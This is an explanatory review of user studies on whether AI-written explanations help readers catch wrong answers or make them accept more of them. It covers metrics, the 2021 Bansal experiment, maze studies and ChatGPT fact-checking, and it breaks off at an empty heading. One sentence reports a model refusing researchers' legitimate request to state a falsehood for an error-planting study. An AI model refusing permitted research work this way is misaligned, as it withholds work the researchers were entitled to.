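# User studies of catching mistakes in AI-generated explanations and step-by-step answers

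## What the studies measure and how to read their numbers

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rarely give only an answer. They write step-by-step working in ordinary language before answering (a chain of thought), or add a justification afterwards (a post-hoc explanation). Because the models also make mistakes, researchers in human-computer interaction, education and machine learning have run experiments to test whether this material helps readers catch a wrong answer or makes them more likely to accept one. Some of these experiments predate chatbots and use advice from classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories.

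Suppose someone asks a model the following. A jacket costs $80. A shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% sales tax to the reduced price. What does the customer pay? The model writes:

1. The discount is 25% of $80, which is $20.
2. The reduced price is $80 − $20 = $60.
3. The tax is 10% of $80, which is $8.
4. The customer pays $60 + $8 = $68.

Step 3 taxes the old price. The tax should be $6 and the total $66.

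Showing the working is meant to help readers find mistakes. A reader who sees only "$68" has to redo the whole calculation to find the error, while one who sees the working can stop at the third line and ask why the tax is applied to $80. But the working may also make the wrong answer more convincing. Every multiplication and addition in the four lines is correct and the layout looks careful, so someone skimming may trust $68 more than if it had appeared alone. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) raises a similar question about whether explanations improve decisions beyond what the AI's answer does by itself, or mainly affect people's confidence.

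Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that an explanation derived from the case and the AI's recommendation adds no information beyond them, so a perfectly rational reader would make the same decision without it. For example, someone who could calculate percentages instantly would gain nothing from the four lines about the jacket. Any effect on real readers, good or bad, comes from their limited time, skill and attention, and only experiments can measure it.

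### Decision experiments and checking experiments

In a decision experiment, people see a question and an AI's answer, with or without an explanation, and accept or reject the answer. Researchers mainly want to compare the two versions. In a between-subjects design, they randomly assign each participant to one version and compare the groups. In an invented example from Guo and colleagues, 100 people see one kind of explanation and another 100 see a different kind. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance is an effect of the explanation. Researchers can instead show every participant both versions. This takes fewer people, but habits they pick up under one version can carry over to the other.

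Designs also differ in whether participants answer the question themselves before they see the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that 20 used this two-step procedure. It lets researchers see directly whether the advice changed anyone's mind. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people may stick to their first guess, and that in many real settings nobody forms an independent answer first.

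A checking experiment gives people a solution and asks them to look for errors. It may ask only for a verdict on the whole solution, or it may also require localization, which means naming the step where the error occurs. A reader who rejects an incorrect solution to a problem about a discounted jacket because "the discount looks too big" would be scored correct on the verdict but not on localization.

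### Acceptance, discrimination and accuracy

Most results from decision experiments reduce to three numbers. Let p be the AI's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. Let R be the acceptance rate for right answers and W the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Then:

- Judgment accuracy = pR + (1 − p)(1 − W)
- Discrimination = R − W
- Share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − p)W / (pR + (1 − p)W)

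Judgment accuracy is the share of answers that a person judges correctly, by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Discrimination does not depend on p. It is 1 for a person who accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, and 0 for a person who accepts both at the same rate. Medical statisticians use the same quantity to evaluate diagnostic tests and call it Youden's J. The last measure matters most to people affected by the accepted answers. Schoeffer and colleagues report its complement, the share of accepted answers that are right, as the "precision of adherence".

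Researchers call accepting a wrong AI answer overreliance, and W is its rate. Guo and colleagues object to this usage. If an AI is right 95 times in 100 and a person cannot spot the other five, accepting every answer is the best available policy, yet the usual definition counts five cases of overreliance. Their own definition compares how often a person follows the AI with how often an ideally rational person would, and it treats failure to tell good advice from bad as a separate loss. Their objection is fair as a point about blame, but W is still worth knowing because a wrong answer does the same damage whether or not it was reasonable to accept it.

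Many papers report less than this. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured accuracy, the most common measure. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. That figure equals pR + (1 − p)W, which combines agreement with right answers and agreement with wrong ones, so it cannot by itself show whether anyone caught a mistake.

### When an explanation improves accuracy

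Suppose an explanation raises the acceptance rate for right answers by r and the rate for wrong answers by w. Substituting R + r and W + w into the formula for judgment accuracy and subtracting the original leaves

change in accuracy = pr − (1 − p)w.

Accuracy improves when pr > (1 − p)w, or equivalently when p > w / (r + w). This condition does not depend on the starting values of R and W.

If r = 0.10 and w = 0.20, the explanation has twice as large an effect on wrong answers as on right ones. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the change is 0.09 − 0.02, a gain of 7 points. With an AI that is right half the time, it is 0.05 − 0.10, a loss of 5 points. The change is zero when the AI is right two thirds of the time. The table gives the remaining measures for people who start at R = 0.80 and W = 0.40.

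| | p = 0.9, no explanation | p = 0.9, explanation | p = 0.5, no explanation | p = 0.5, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment accuracy | 78% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Share of all answers accepted | 76% | 87% | 60% | 75% |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 answers | 40 | 60 | 200 | 300 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 5.3% | 6.9% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| Discrimination | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

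People were more accurate with the better AI, but they also accepted 50% more wrong answers and became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A paper that reported only accuracy would make this look like a success. The gain comes entirely from the 90 extra right answers people accepted in every 1,000, which outnumber the 20 extra wrong ones because the AI is seldom wrong.

People can gain accuracy without telling right answers from wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues consider someone who accepts a fixed share of an AI's answers regardless of their quality. If the AI is right 70% of the time, accepting half of its answers gives 50% accuracy and accepting 90% gives 66%. This person can never be more accurate than the AI alone, but any explanation that leads them to accept more answers will appear to help.

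The same paper describes two imaginary explanations that accuracy alone cannot distinguish, because both raise it from 50% to 60% with that AI. With the first, people accept only 30% of the answers, all of them right, so R is 43% and W is 0%. With the second, they accept 90% of the answers, including every wrong one, so R is 86% and W is 100%.

The condition also applies in the opposite direction, when an explanation makes people more sceptical. An explanation that cuts acceptance of right answers by 5 percentage points and of wrong ones by 20 improves discrimination by 0.15. With the AI that is right 90% of the time, it still lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, because the extra scepticism leads people to reject more right answers than wrong ones. With the AI that is right half the time, it raises accuracy by 7.5 points.

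The calculations above assume that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, which is often untrue. If it is k times as bad, the explanation helps on balance only when pr exceeds k(1 − p)w. In the first example, where p = 0.9, the 7-point gain becomes a net loss once k exceeds 4.5. The ratio would easily be higher than that for drug doses, but not for film recommendations.

### Rejecting an answer and finding the right one

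Someone who rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question has the right answer. With four options, they still have to choose among the other three, and with an open question like the one about the jacket, they still have to work out $66. Schoeffer and colleagues derive their main results for two-option tasks and note that tasks with more options would need an adjusted scheme, because a person can override a mistaken recommendation and still decide wrongly. Many experiments score the participant's final answer. In those experiments, the second term of the accuracy formula shrinks to (1 − p)(1 − W)s, where s is the chance that someone who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one.

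This can reverse a result. If the AI that is right half the time answers questions with four options, and people who reject its answer guess among the other three, s is one third. Final-answer accuracy then rises from 50% without the explanation to just under 52% with it, even though judgment accuracy falls from 70% to 65%. People reject fewer wrong answers when they see the explanation, but this lowers final accuracy only a little because most of those rejections would have led to another wrong answer. So a rise in final scores on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that people have become better at catching errors.

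### Why a detection rate needs a false alarm rate

Checking experiments usually report the detection rate first, which is the share of flawed solutions in which people report an error. The other flawed solutions are misses. A false alarm is a report of an error in a solution that has none. These measures correspond to those for decisions if "no error found" counts as acceptance. W is then the miss rate, 1 − R is the false alarm rate, and discrimination is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate.

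A person who marks every solution as flawed detects 100% of errors. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are designing a test of how well people work with AI, observe in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that scoring only detections "rewards suspicion". They place true but surprising statements beside the errors to catch people who object to everything. If two checkers both detect 80% of errors, but one wrongly flags 10% of sound solutions and the other 60%, their discrimination (detection rate minus false alarm rate) is 0.70 and 0.20 respectively. An experiment in which every solution contains an error could not distinguish these checkers, because it has no sound solutions for them to flag.

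The proportion of flawed items also affects how many flags are correct. If half of 100 solutions are flawed, the better checker flags 45, and 40 of those flags are correct. If only five are flawed and the checker's skill stays the same, it flags four real errors and nine or ten sound solutions, so about 70% of its flags are wrong.

People may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In visual search, where people look for a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag or a tumour in a scan, laboratory tasks commonly include a target in half of the images. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, review evidence that miss rates rise from about 10% to 30–40% when targets become rare, mostly because observers demand more evidence before they report one. False alarms usually fall at the same time, and the effect depends heavily on whether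 observers are told after each trial if they were right. The effect may not carry over to reading a solution, which is a different task, but a detection rate measured on a set in which half the items are flawed may not hold for work in which few are.

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates skill from this kind of caution. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate AI outputs. Its measure of skill is

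d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The two checkers score 2.1 and 0.6. A second number, the criterion, records how much evidence a person requires before reporting an error. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement figures fail to reveal whether an AI tool has moved this threshold.

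The distinction also casts some doubt on simple discrimination, R − W. In the table above, R − W falls from 0.40 to 0.30 when the explanation appears, but d′, which for decisions is z(R) − z(W), falls only from 1.09 to 1.03. By this measure, people mostly became readier to accept answers and lost hardly any ability to tell right ones from wrong, and the drop in R − W was largely a by-product. This interpretation depends on the theory's assumption of normal curves, which R − W does not need. With few items per person, d′ is also hard to estimate because a rate of 0 or 100% makes it infinite, whereas R − W can always be computed. R − W is therefore the better measure for comparing experiments that report little else, although a modest drop in it can reflect a change in willingness to accept answers more than a change in skill.

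### Planted and natural errors

To score how well people catch mistakes, researchers have to know which solutions are wrong. One way is to insert a mistake into a correct solution, so they know it is there and where it is. They can then use the original solution to measure false alarms. Peh and colleagues found that a model instructed to state a falsehood refused, and sometimes revealed the plan by explaining why, so they have software insert the errors after the model has replied.

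Natural errors are those a model makes unprompted. They are closer to what people meet in use, but studies can include only the ones someone has already found, which skews the sample. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes this trade-off for code. Its natural bugs came from answers that a human rater had already faulted, and were typically easier to spot. Its planted bugs were harder to catch and more severe on average, but did not follow models' usual pattern of mistakes. A miss rate on planted errors could therefore overstate or understate the rate in ordinary use, depending on how subtle the planted errors are.

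An attempt to plant an error can also fail to produce one. In *FLAWS* (2025), a collection of scientific papers into which language models inserted errors, human annotators judged 53 of 59 insertions by one model and 57 of 59 by another to be valid errors. If nobody had checked the insertions, a reader who correctly accepted one of the other eight would be scored as missing an error. Conversely, if a supposedly sound solution contains a natural error that the researchers overlooked, a reader who finds it is scored as raising a false alarm.

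## The 2021 experiment in which explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong advice

Around 2020 the published evidence seemed to favour explanations. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews, estimate house prices or predict loan defaults did better when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed seven such experiments. In all seven, the AI alone did better than people did, either alone or with its help. They then ran their own experiment with an AI about as accurate as its users, and presented it in 2021 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. People who saw explanations did better when the AI was right, but on two of the three tasks they did worse when it was wrong.

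### Why the earlier experiments could not settle the question

In one of the seven experiments, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Alone they were right 51.1% of the time, close to chance. The AI was right 87.0% of the time, and people who saw its advice and explanations were right 74.6% of the time. Anyone who copied the AI on every review would have scored 87.0%, so the explanations could have raised people's scores merely by persuading them to copy it more often. In two other experiments, people with the AI's help also did better than people alone but worse than the AI. When estimating house prices, people alone were off by $331,000 on average, people with the AI by $232,000, and the AI by $200,000. The differences were smaller when predicting people's income, where people alone scored 65%, people with the AI 73%, and the AI 75%.

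Bansal and colleagues set a stricter standard, called complementary performance, which requires the person and the AI together to be more accurate than either alone. A person who always copies the AI can only match its accuracy, so the two have to correct some of each other's mistakes. They have more chances to do so when they are about equally accurate, because a much more accurate AI makes few mistakes that its user would have avoided.

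### Three tasks and an evenly matched AI

In two of the tasks, participants decided whether customer reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative. One task used beer reviews and the other used book reviews. In the third, participants answered questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which require careful reasoning but no special knowledge. The AI was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that the researchers trained further to choose among the possible answers. They measured how well people did without help, then picked items on which the AI did about as well.

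| Task | Items | Options per item | People alone, in pilot tests | AI alone | Items the AI got wrong | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 2 | 87% | 84% | 8 | 566 |
| Book reviews | 50 | 2 | 85% | 84% | 8 | 552 |
| LSAT questions | 20 | 4 | 67% | 65% | 7 | 508 |

The 1,626 participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The researchers assigned them at random to conditions of about 100 people each:

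- One group worked without the AI.
- A second saw the AI's recommended answer and its confidence in that answer as a percentage.
- A third also saw reasons for the recommended answer.
- A fourth saw reasons for the recommended answer and for the runner-up, which makes a two-sided explanation.
- A fifth saw "adaptive" explanations, which gave reasons for one answer when the AI was confident and for two when its confidence fell below a threshold.

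The second group is the relevant baseline because a classifier produces a confidence score anyway. Explanations are worth adding only if they help people who can already see that score.

For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words. A program called LIME estimated how much each word had contributed to the classifier's answer, and the interface coloured the most influential ones. Participants in the pilot had complained that these highlights often made no sense, so another group saw adaptive explanations, with phrases chosen by hand by one of the researchers.

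The payment scheme discouraged workers from simply copying the AI on the reviews. Workers earned 5 cents for each correct decision, with an extra 50 cents if they got more than 90% right and a dollar if they got more than 95%. The AI scored 84%, so copying it would not have earned a bonus. The incentive was weaker on the LSAT questions. Workers earned 30 cents per correct answer and larger bonuses at 30%, 50% and 85%, so someone who copied the AI's 65% would still have earned the 50% bonus.

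After every item, participants learned whether they had been right, so they could work out how far to trust the AI, and some did. One person reading book reviews stopped taking its advice after two wrong answers. Another, reading beer reviews, got several wrong alone and then followed the AI every time. Few people get such prompt feedback outside a laboratory, and without it they might notice the AI's mistakes more slowly.

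### What happened when the AI was right and when it was wrong

Even without explanations, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, participants who saw only the recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, against 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. Participants who also saw reasons for the top answer were right 88% of the time, a difference well within chance. No kind of explanation made participants significantly more accurate than confidence alone did on any task, and phrases the researcher chose by hand worked no better than those chosen by LIME. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) similarly reports that, in a later experiment, neither highlighted words nor influential training examples improved decisions once people had the model's prediction and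 confidence.

These flat totals combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw reasons for the top answer did better than the confidence-only group when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. A review can only be positive or negative, so a lower score on the AI's errors means that people accepted more of them, and overreliance rose. The inference is less direct for the LSAT, because some people may have rejected the AI's wrong option and chosen another wrong one.

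The totals barely moved because the AI was right on 42 reviews and wrong on only eight. A gain of one percentage point on the 42 therefore cancels a loss of more than five points on the eight.

The two-sided and adaptive explanations were meant to reduce acceptance of wrong advice. When the AI was unsure and people saw a case for each answer, they agreed with it less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. One possible reason is that the AI had still correctly labelled 18 of the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Someone who becomes warier of all 25 will reject more good advice than bad. To become more accurate, they have to pick out the seven errors, and a highlighted phrase for each answer gives them little help with that.

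Book reviews were the exception. On those, people who saw reasons for the AI's top answer did about 5 points better on its errors than people who saw only its confidence. Across the eight errors in the set, that is two extra catches for every five people. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on books, so participants learned early to discount its advice. In written comments, 30% of the book group said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the LSAT. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is a guess, and it fits poorly with their later remark that the AI's errors on books overlapped more with people's own.

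The experiment is good evidence that explanations can make people accept wrong advice, but weak evidence about how often they do. It had many participants for this field, and the researchers had seen the same pattern in a pilot with 150 workers and a simpler classifier, also on beer reviews. However, everyone who did a given task saw the same seven or eight AI errors, and a different set might have given a different result, as the book reviews did. The significance tests in the main results also cover only overall accuracy, not accuracy split by whether the AI was right or wrong.

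The participants' comments may help explain why the explanations did so little to help them catch errors. Of the sampled participants who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning. Another use, mentioned by 9%, was skimming the review with the help of the highlights.

### Persuasive arguments for wrong options

In the LSAT part of the experiment, unlike the rest, the AI supplied only the choice of option and the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves because they found no program that could write a sensible reason for an LSAT answer. For the right option, one of them cut the preparation book's explanation to two sentences at most. The book gave no arguments for the wrong options, so they wrote one for each, in the same tone and at the same length.

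Participants answered questions like this invented one. A town put speed cameras on its main road last year, and accidents there fell by 30%. The mayor concludes that the cameras made the road safer. Which fact would most weaken that conclusion?

- A. Many drivers consider the cameras unfair.
- B. A bypass that opened in the same month took half of the traffic off the main road.
- C. The cameras were out of order for two months of the year.
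- D. A neighbouring town without cameras has more accidents.

The correct answer is B. Suppose the AI recommends C and gives this argument: "Accidents fell over the year as a whole, although the cameras worked for only part of it. Something other than the cameras must therefore explain the fall." The argument is flawed because ten months of working cameras could easily account for the whole drop, and drivers may have slowed down for the broken ones too. But both sentences sound reasonable, and even a reader who suspects an error has to go back and think about the bypass, which is missing from the argument.

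When the AI erred, participants were reading a capable person's best case for a wrong answer. That part of the experiment tests how people respond to persuasive argument, but it cannot show how they respond to explanations written by a model, which might be easier to see through because they are clumsier, or harder because they are more fluent.

RoBERTa and LIME are now outdated. RoBERTa could choose an option but not give a reason for it, and LIME could only mark words. Current language models can easily write arguments like the one for C, so later experiments test text that the model itself writes: justifications of factual answers, reasoning traces (the full text that a reasoning model generates before its final answer), worked solutions and proofs.

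### Mazes, where checking can be cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reply that experiments like this one used the wrong kind of task. In their view, people decide whether to check advice by weighing the effort against what a correct answer is worth to them. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if checking it takes much less work than solving the problem. A beer review is so easy to judge that highlights save no effort, and an argument for an LSAT answer is about as hard to assess as the question itself, so they would not expect an explanation to help with either.

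To vary the two kinds of effort separately, the researchers used mazes with four marked exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. Easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people working alone had scored in pilots. Some participants saw only the named exit. Others also saw the AI's route, either as a coloured line on the maze or as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. Participants were told whether their answers were right during training, but not during the test.

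The paper reports five studies with 731 participants in all, and the table gives the main results from three of them. The estimates are on the statistical model's scale, not in percentage points, so they show each effect's direction and how certain it is. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no change.

| Change | Mazes | Estimated drop in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
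| From named exit only to coloured line | Easy | 0.2 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| From named exit only to coloured line | Medium | 0.9 | −0.3 to 2.1 |
| From named exit only to coloured line | Hard | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| From written directions to coloured line | Medium | 1.6 | 0.6 to 2.8 |
| From written directions to coloured line | Hard | 1.6 | 0.7 to 2.6 |
| From a bonus of 1 cent per maze to 50 cents | Hard | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.5 |

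The coloured line helped on hard mazes, where it saves a long search, but made no detectable difference on easy ones. The researchers had also predicted a benefit on medium mazes but did not find one. The line helped on hard mazes again in a new group of 114 people, who also accepted fewer wrong answers when more money was at stake. Written directions give the same route, but the reader has to trace them square by square, and they did no better than naming the exit alone. In a final study, people could give up some of their pay for an explanation. They gave up more for the coloured line than for written directions, and more on medium mazes than on easy ones.

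In one version, the line marking the route turned blue after passing through a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. But only 15 people saw this version, and each was shown only three wrong answers. The program that drew the line also needed information about where the route broke the rules, and a real system with that information could have withheld the answer.

Even the plain coloured line showed errors more clearly than most explanations can, because a wrong answer always came with a visible break in the route. Mistakes in ordinary text often have no such sign, as in the jacket calculation, where the third line is a correct multiplication and nothing on the page shows that it starts from the wrong price. The maze experiments therefore show that people will catch errors when an explanation makes them easy to see, but they don't show how often explanations in words do that.

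Before turning to mazes, the researchers tried the same idea on questions about Wikipedia passages, a test they report only in an appendix. The answer was highlighted in one paragraph in the easy version and in five in the hard one. The effect did not look large, and they stopped early without publishing the figures. They blame the task, since many participants skimmed the five paragraphs for key words. They may well be right, but this was the test closest to everyday use of a language model, and it did not support the theory.

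The theory also does not fully account for what Bansal and colleagues found. If checking an explanation takes too much effort, people should ignore it and accept wrong answers as often as they would without it, as happened with the written directions in the mazes. But on the beer reviews and LSAT questions, people did worse on the AI's errors with an explanation than without one. The explanations must have persuaded them, and Bansal and colleagues point to older psychology research in which people who heard an explanation became more inclined to believe a claim even when the explanation was wrong. Low pay does not obviously explain the result, at least for the LSAT, where a correct answer earned 30 cents.

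### Which explanations a reader can check

Fok and Weld, two members of the 2021 team, later argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let the reader verify the answer. In their view, it hardly matters for a single decision whether the explanation truthfully describes how the AI reached that answer.

They illustrate this with two explanations that look alike. Asked where Einstein was born, an AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, which is all the reader needs. Asked whether a film review is positive, an AI answers yes and highlights praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighted words are in the review and are positive, but they can't establish whether the review as a whole is positive.

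For some questions, one answer is easier to verify than the other. A route to the exit proves that a maze can be solved, but a route that crosses a wall shows only that this attempt failed. Changing the question can also make a good explanation useless. If every exit can be reached and the task is to find the nearest, a route to one exit doesn't show whether another is nearer. Fok and Weld predict that people would then need to see the shortest route to every exit. They have not tested this, but LSAT questions are similar because they ask for the best of four options, and an argument for one doesn't cover the other three. The two-sided explanations in the 2021 experiment covered two of the four options and did not raise accuracy.

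To support their rule, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people working with the AI did better than either alone. Neither was true of 21 results, and both were true of five. In the other three, two of them from the 2021 experiment, the explanations did not allow verification but people with the AI still did better than either alone. They also did so when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. This pattern may be neater than the evidence warrants, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as verifiable, already knowing how the studies had come out. They also list an experiment with trivia questions among the five successes, although the 2021 paper had named it as one in which the AI alone did best. The rule is a plausible account of when explanations help, but the survey is not an independent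 test of it.

People who can always tell whether an AI is right must still find the correct answer themselves when it is wrong. Fok and Weld imagine two such people working with an AI that labels 10% of images correctly. Alone, one person would label 80% of the images correctly and the other 50%. With the AI's help, they would reach 82% and 55%.

In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Vasconcelos concedes that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than the task takes to do.

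### Liking an explanation and deciding well

People's own reports of which explanations help them are a poor guide to which ones improve their accuracy. In the 2021 experiment, 70% of participants on the beer reviews found the AI useful when they saw adaptive explanations that a researcher had chosen, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The ratings on the other two tasks differed by 16 and 18 points. Accuracy did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks.

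Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that participants preferred one type of explanation but performed better with the other. Participants judged from photographs of 24 meals whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. For half of the meals, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. For the other half, it showed photographs of four meals that the AI classed as similar.

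Most of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation preferred the ingredient lists (63%), trusted them more (65%) and found them more helpful (68%). When the AI was right, the two kinds worked about equally well, with people answering correctly 81% of the time with the lists and 78% with the photographs. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the photographs. The question had only two answers, so everyone who answered incorrectly in these cases gave the same answer as the AI. Overreliance was therefore 52% with the lists and 37% with the photographs. Discrimination was 0.29 with the lists and 0.41 with the photographs.

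The photographs probably helped because they made some errors visible at a glance. In one case the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the pictures beside the plate revealed the mistake. An ingredient list can contain the same kind of error, but the reader has to compare each word with the picture to find it.

The same experiment also shows how easily an overall score can make explanations look more helpful than they are. People were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with the AI's advice and 74% with advice and explanations. Explanations raised accuracy, but people still did no better than the AI alone, the pattern Bansal and colleagues criticised in the earlier work.

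In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked 183 people to predict what the AI would answer, a common way to test whether an explanation makes sense to readers. This time 62% preferred the photographs. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can make a decision after only glancing at it. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

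## Explanations of factual answers written by language models

Chatbots usually add a few sentences of supporting detail when they answer a factual question. Someone who doesn't know the subject can look those details up or check that they are consistent with each other and with the answer. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often people catch wrong answers this way, and how often the details persuade them that a wrong answer is right.

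### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to decide whether claims were true or false. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection for which people had used Wikipedia to write statements that would fool other people. The researchers drew 200 of them, half true and half false, and used only claims that take at least two Wikipedia sentences to verify. Each participant judged 20 claims, in one of five groups of 16 people:

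- One group saw only the claim.
- One also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had ranked as most relevant.
- One saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation.
- One saw a two-sided explanation, in which ChatGPT argued that the claim was true and then that it was false, with no overall verdict.
- One saw the paragraphs together with ChatGPT's verdict and explanation.

ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and received the same ten paragraphs before it wrote anything. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time with these paragraphs and 59.5% without them.

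One claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT called this true, explaining that Voyager 2 flew past in August 1989 and is still the only spacecraft to have visited, and that Neptune has 14 known moons. These details support the answer, but a reader who has never heard of Voyager 2 cannot tell from them whether another spacecraft visited later.

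People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. The Wikipedia paragraphs raised that to 73% and ChatGPT's explanation raised it to 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People spent 1.0 minutes on each claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the paragraphs. On these totals the explanations seem the better choice, although ChatGPT alone was slightly more accurate than the people who read its explanations.

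The researchers then separated the claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly from those it had got wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.10 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.33 |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.22 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 0.29 |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.30 |

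An accuracy of 35% on ChatGPT's errors means people accepted 65% of them. In the last column, agreement with ChatGPT's verdict counts as acceptance, even for the three groups that never saw the verdict.

Without any help, people were already right more often on the claims ChatGPT got right than on those it got wrong, presumably because some claims are hard for everyone. Compared with no help, the explanation raised people's accuracy by 26 points where ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 14 where it was wrong. Discrimination still rose from 0.10 to 0.22, so the explanation gave readers some help in telling right verdicts from wrong ones, though less than the paragraphs did.

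People were 8 points more accurate with the explanation than with the paragraphs when the model's verdict was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong, so the explanation helps overall only if the model is right more than 70% of the time. If those rates held for other models, people would be about 3 points less accurate with explanations from a model that is right 60% of the time, and nearly 7 points more accurate with explanations from one that is right 95% of the time. They would still accept about two thirds of the second model's wrong verdicts.

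The experiment had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdict without reasons, the baseline that mattered most in the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, so the 65% combines the influence of the verdict with that of the explanation. The groups were also small. Each participant saw four or five wrong verdicts, giving about 70 judgements per group. Based on the spread among participants, the 14-point loss is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so a loss is plausible but its size is uncertain.

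Participants also wrote down how they had decided. Among those who correctly overruled a wrong explanation, the most common reason, at 41%, was that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader can notice this contradiction without knowing who Hughes was.

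People who accepted ChatGPT's verdict often wrote that its explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they knew nothing about the topic. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. When people overruled a correct verdict, 46% had relied on their own knowledge or a guess. One of them had toured Alcatraz and seemed to remember a music room for well-behaved inmates, but the prison did not have one.

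People given both the paragraphs and the explanation took the longest, at 2.7 minutes per claim, and still accepted 57% of wrong verdicts. Those given only the explanation accepted 65%, but the difference could be due to chance.

### A case for each side

Si and colleagues hoped that two-sided explanations would stop people from simply adopting ChatGPT's verdict. People's accuracy rose from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% when it was right. Both changes were statistically significant.

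Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided explanations made people 21 points more accurate when the model's verdict was wrong and 14 points less accurate when it was right. They therefore improve overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than 40% of the time. ChatGPT was wrong 22% of the time. At that rate, two-sided explanations lower overall accuracy by about 6 points, even though they help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

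Some of the arguments for the wrong side were easy to dismiss. ChatGPT argued that the Neptune claim was false by citing proposals for future missions and concluding that more than one spacecraft had already been there. It added that 14 known moons contradict the claim of more than 13. Other arguments gave readers no evidence to judge by. One false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins, with 2,326. ChatGPT repeated that ranking when arguing for the claim and correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against it. Someone who doesn't follow baseball has no way to choose between the two rankings, and some participants chose the wrong one.

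People described weighing which side was more convincing in 42% of their written comments on two-sided explanations. In another 27%, both sides had reached the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the false side when the researchers asked it to. Readers would get fewer such clues from a model that argues more skilfully for falsehoods.

The comparison between one-sided and two-sided explanations is also somewhat confounded. People who saw both arguments never learned which side ChatGPT favoured, so some of the 14-point loss may come from the missing verdict rather than the second argument. In the 2021 experiment, people who saw reasons for two answers still saw the AI's recommendation.

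### Links and contradictions

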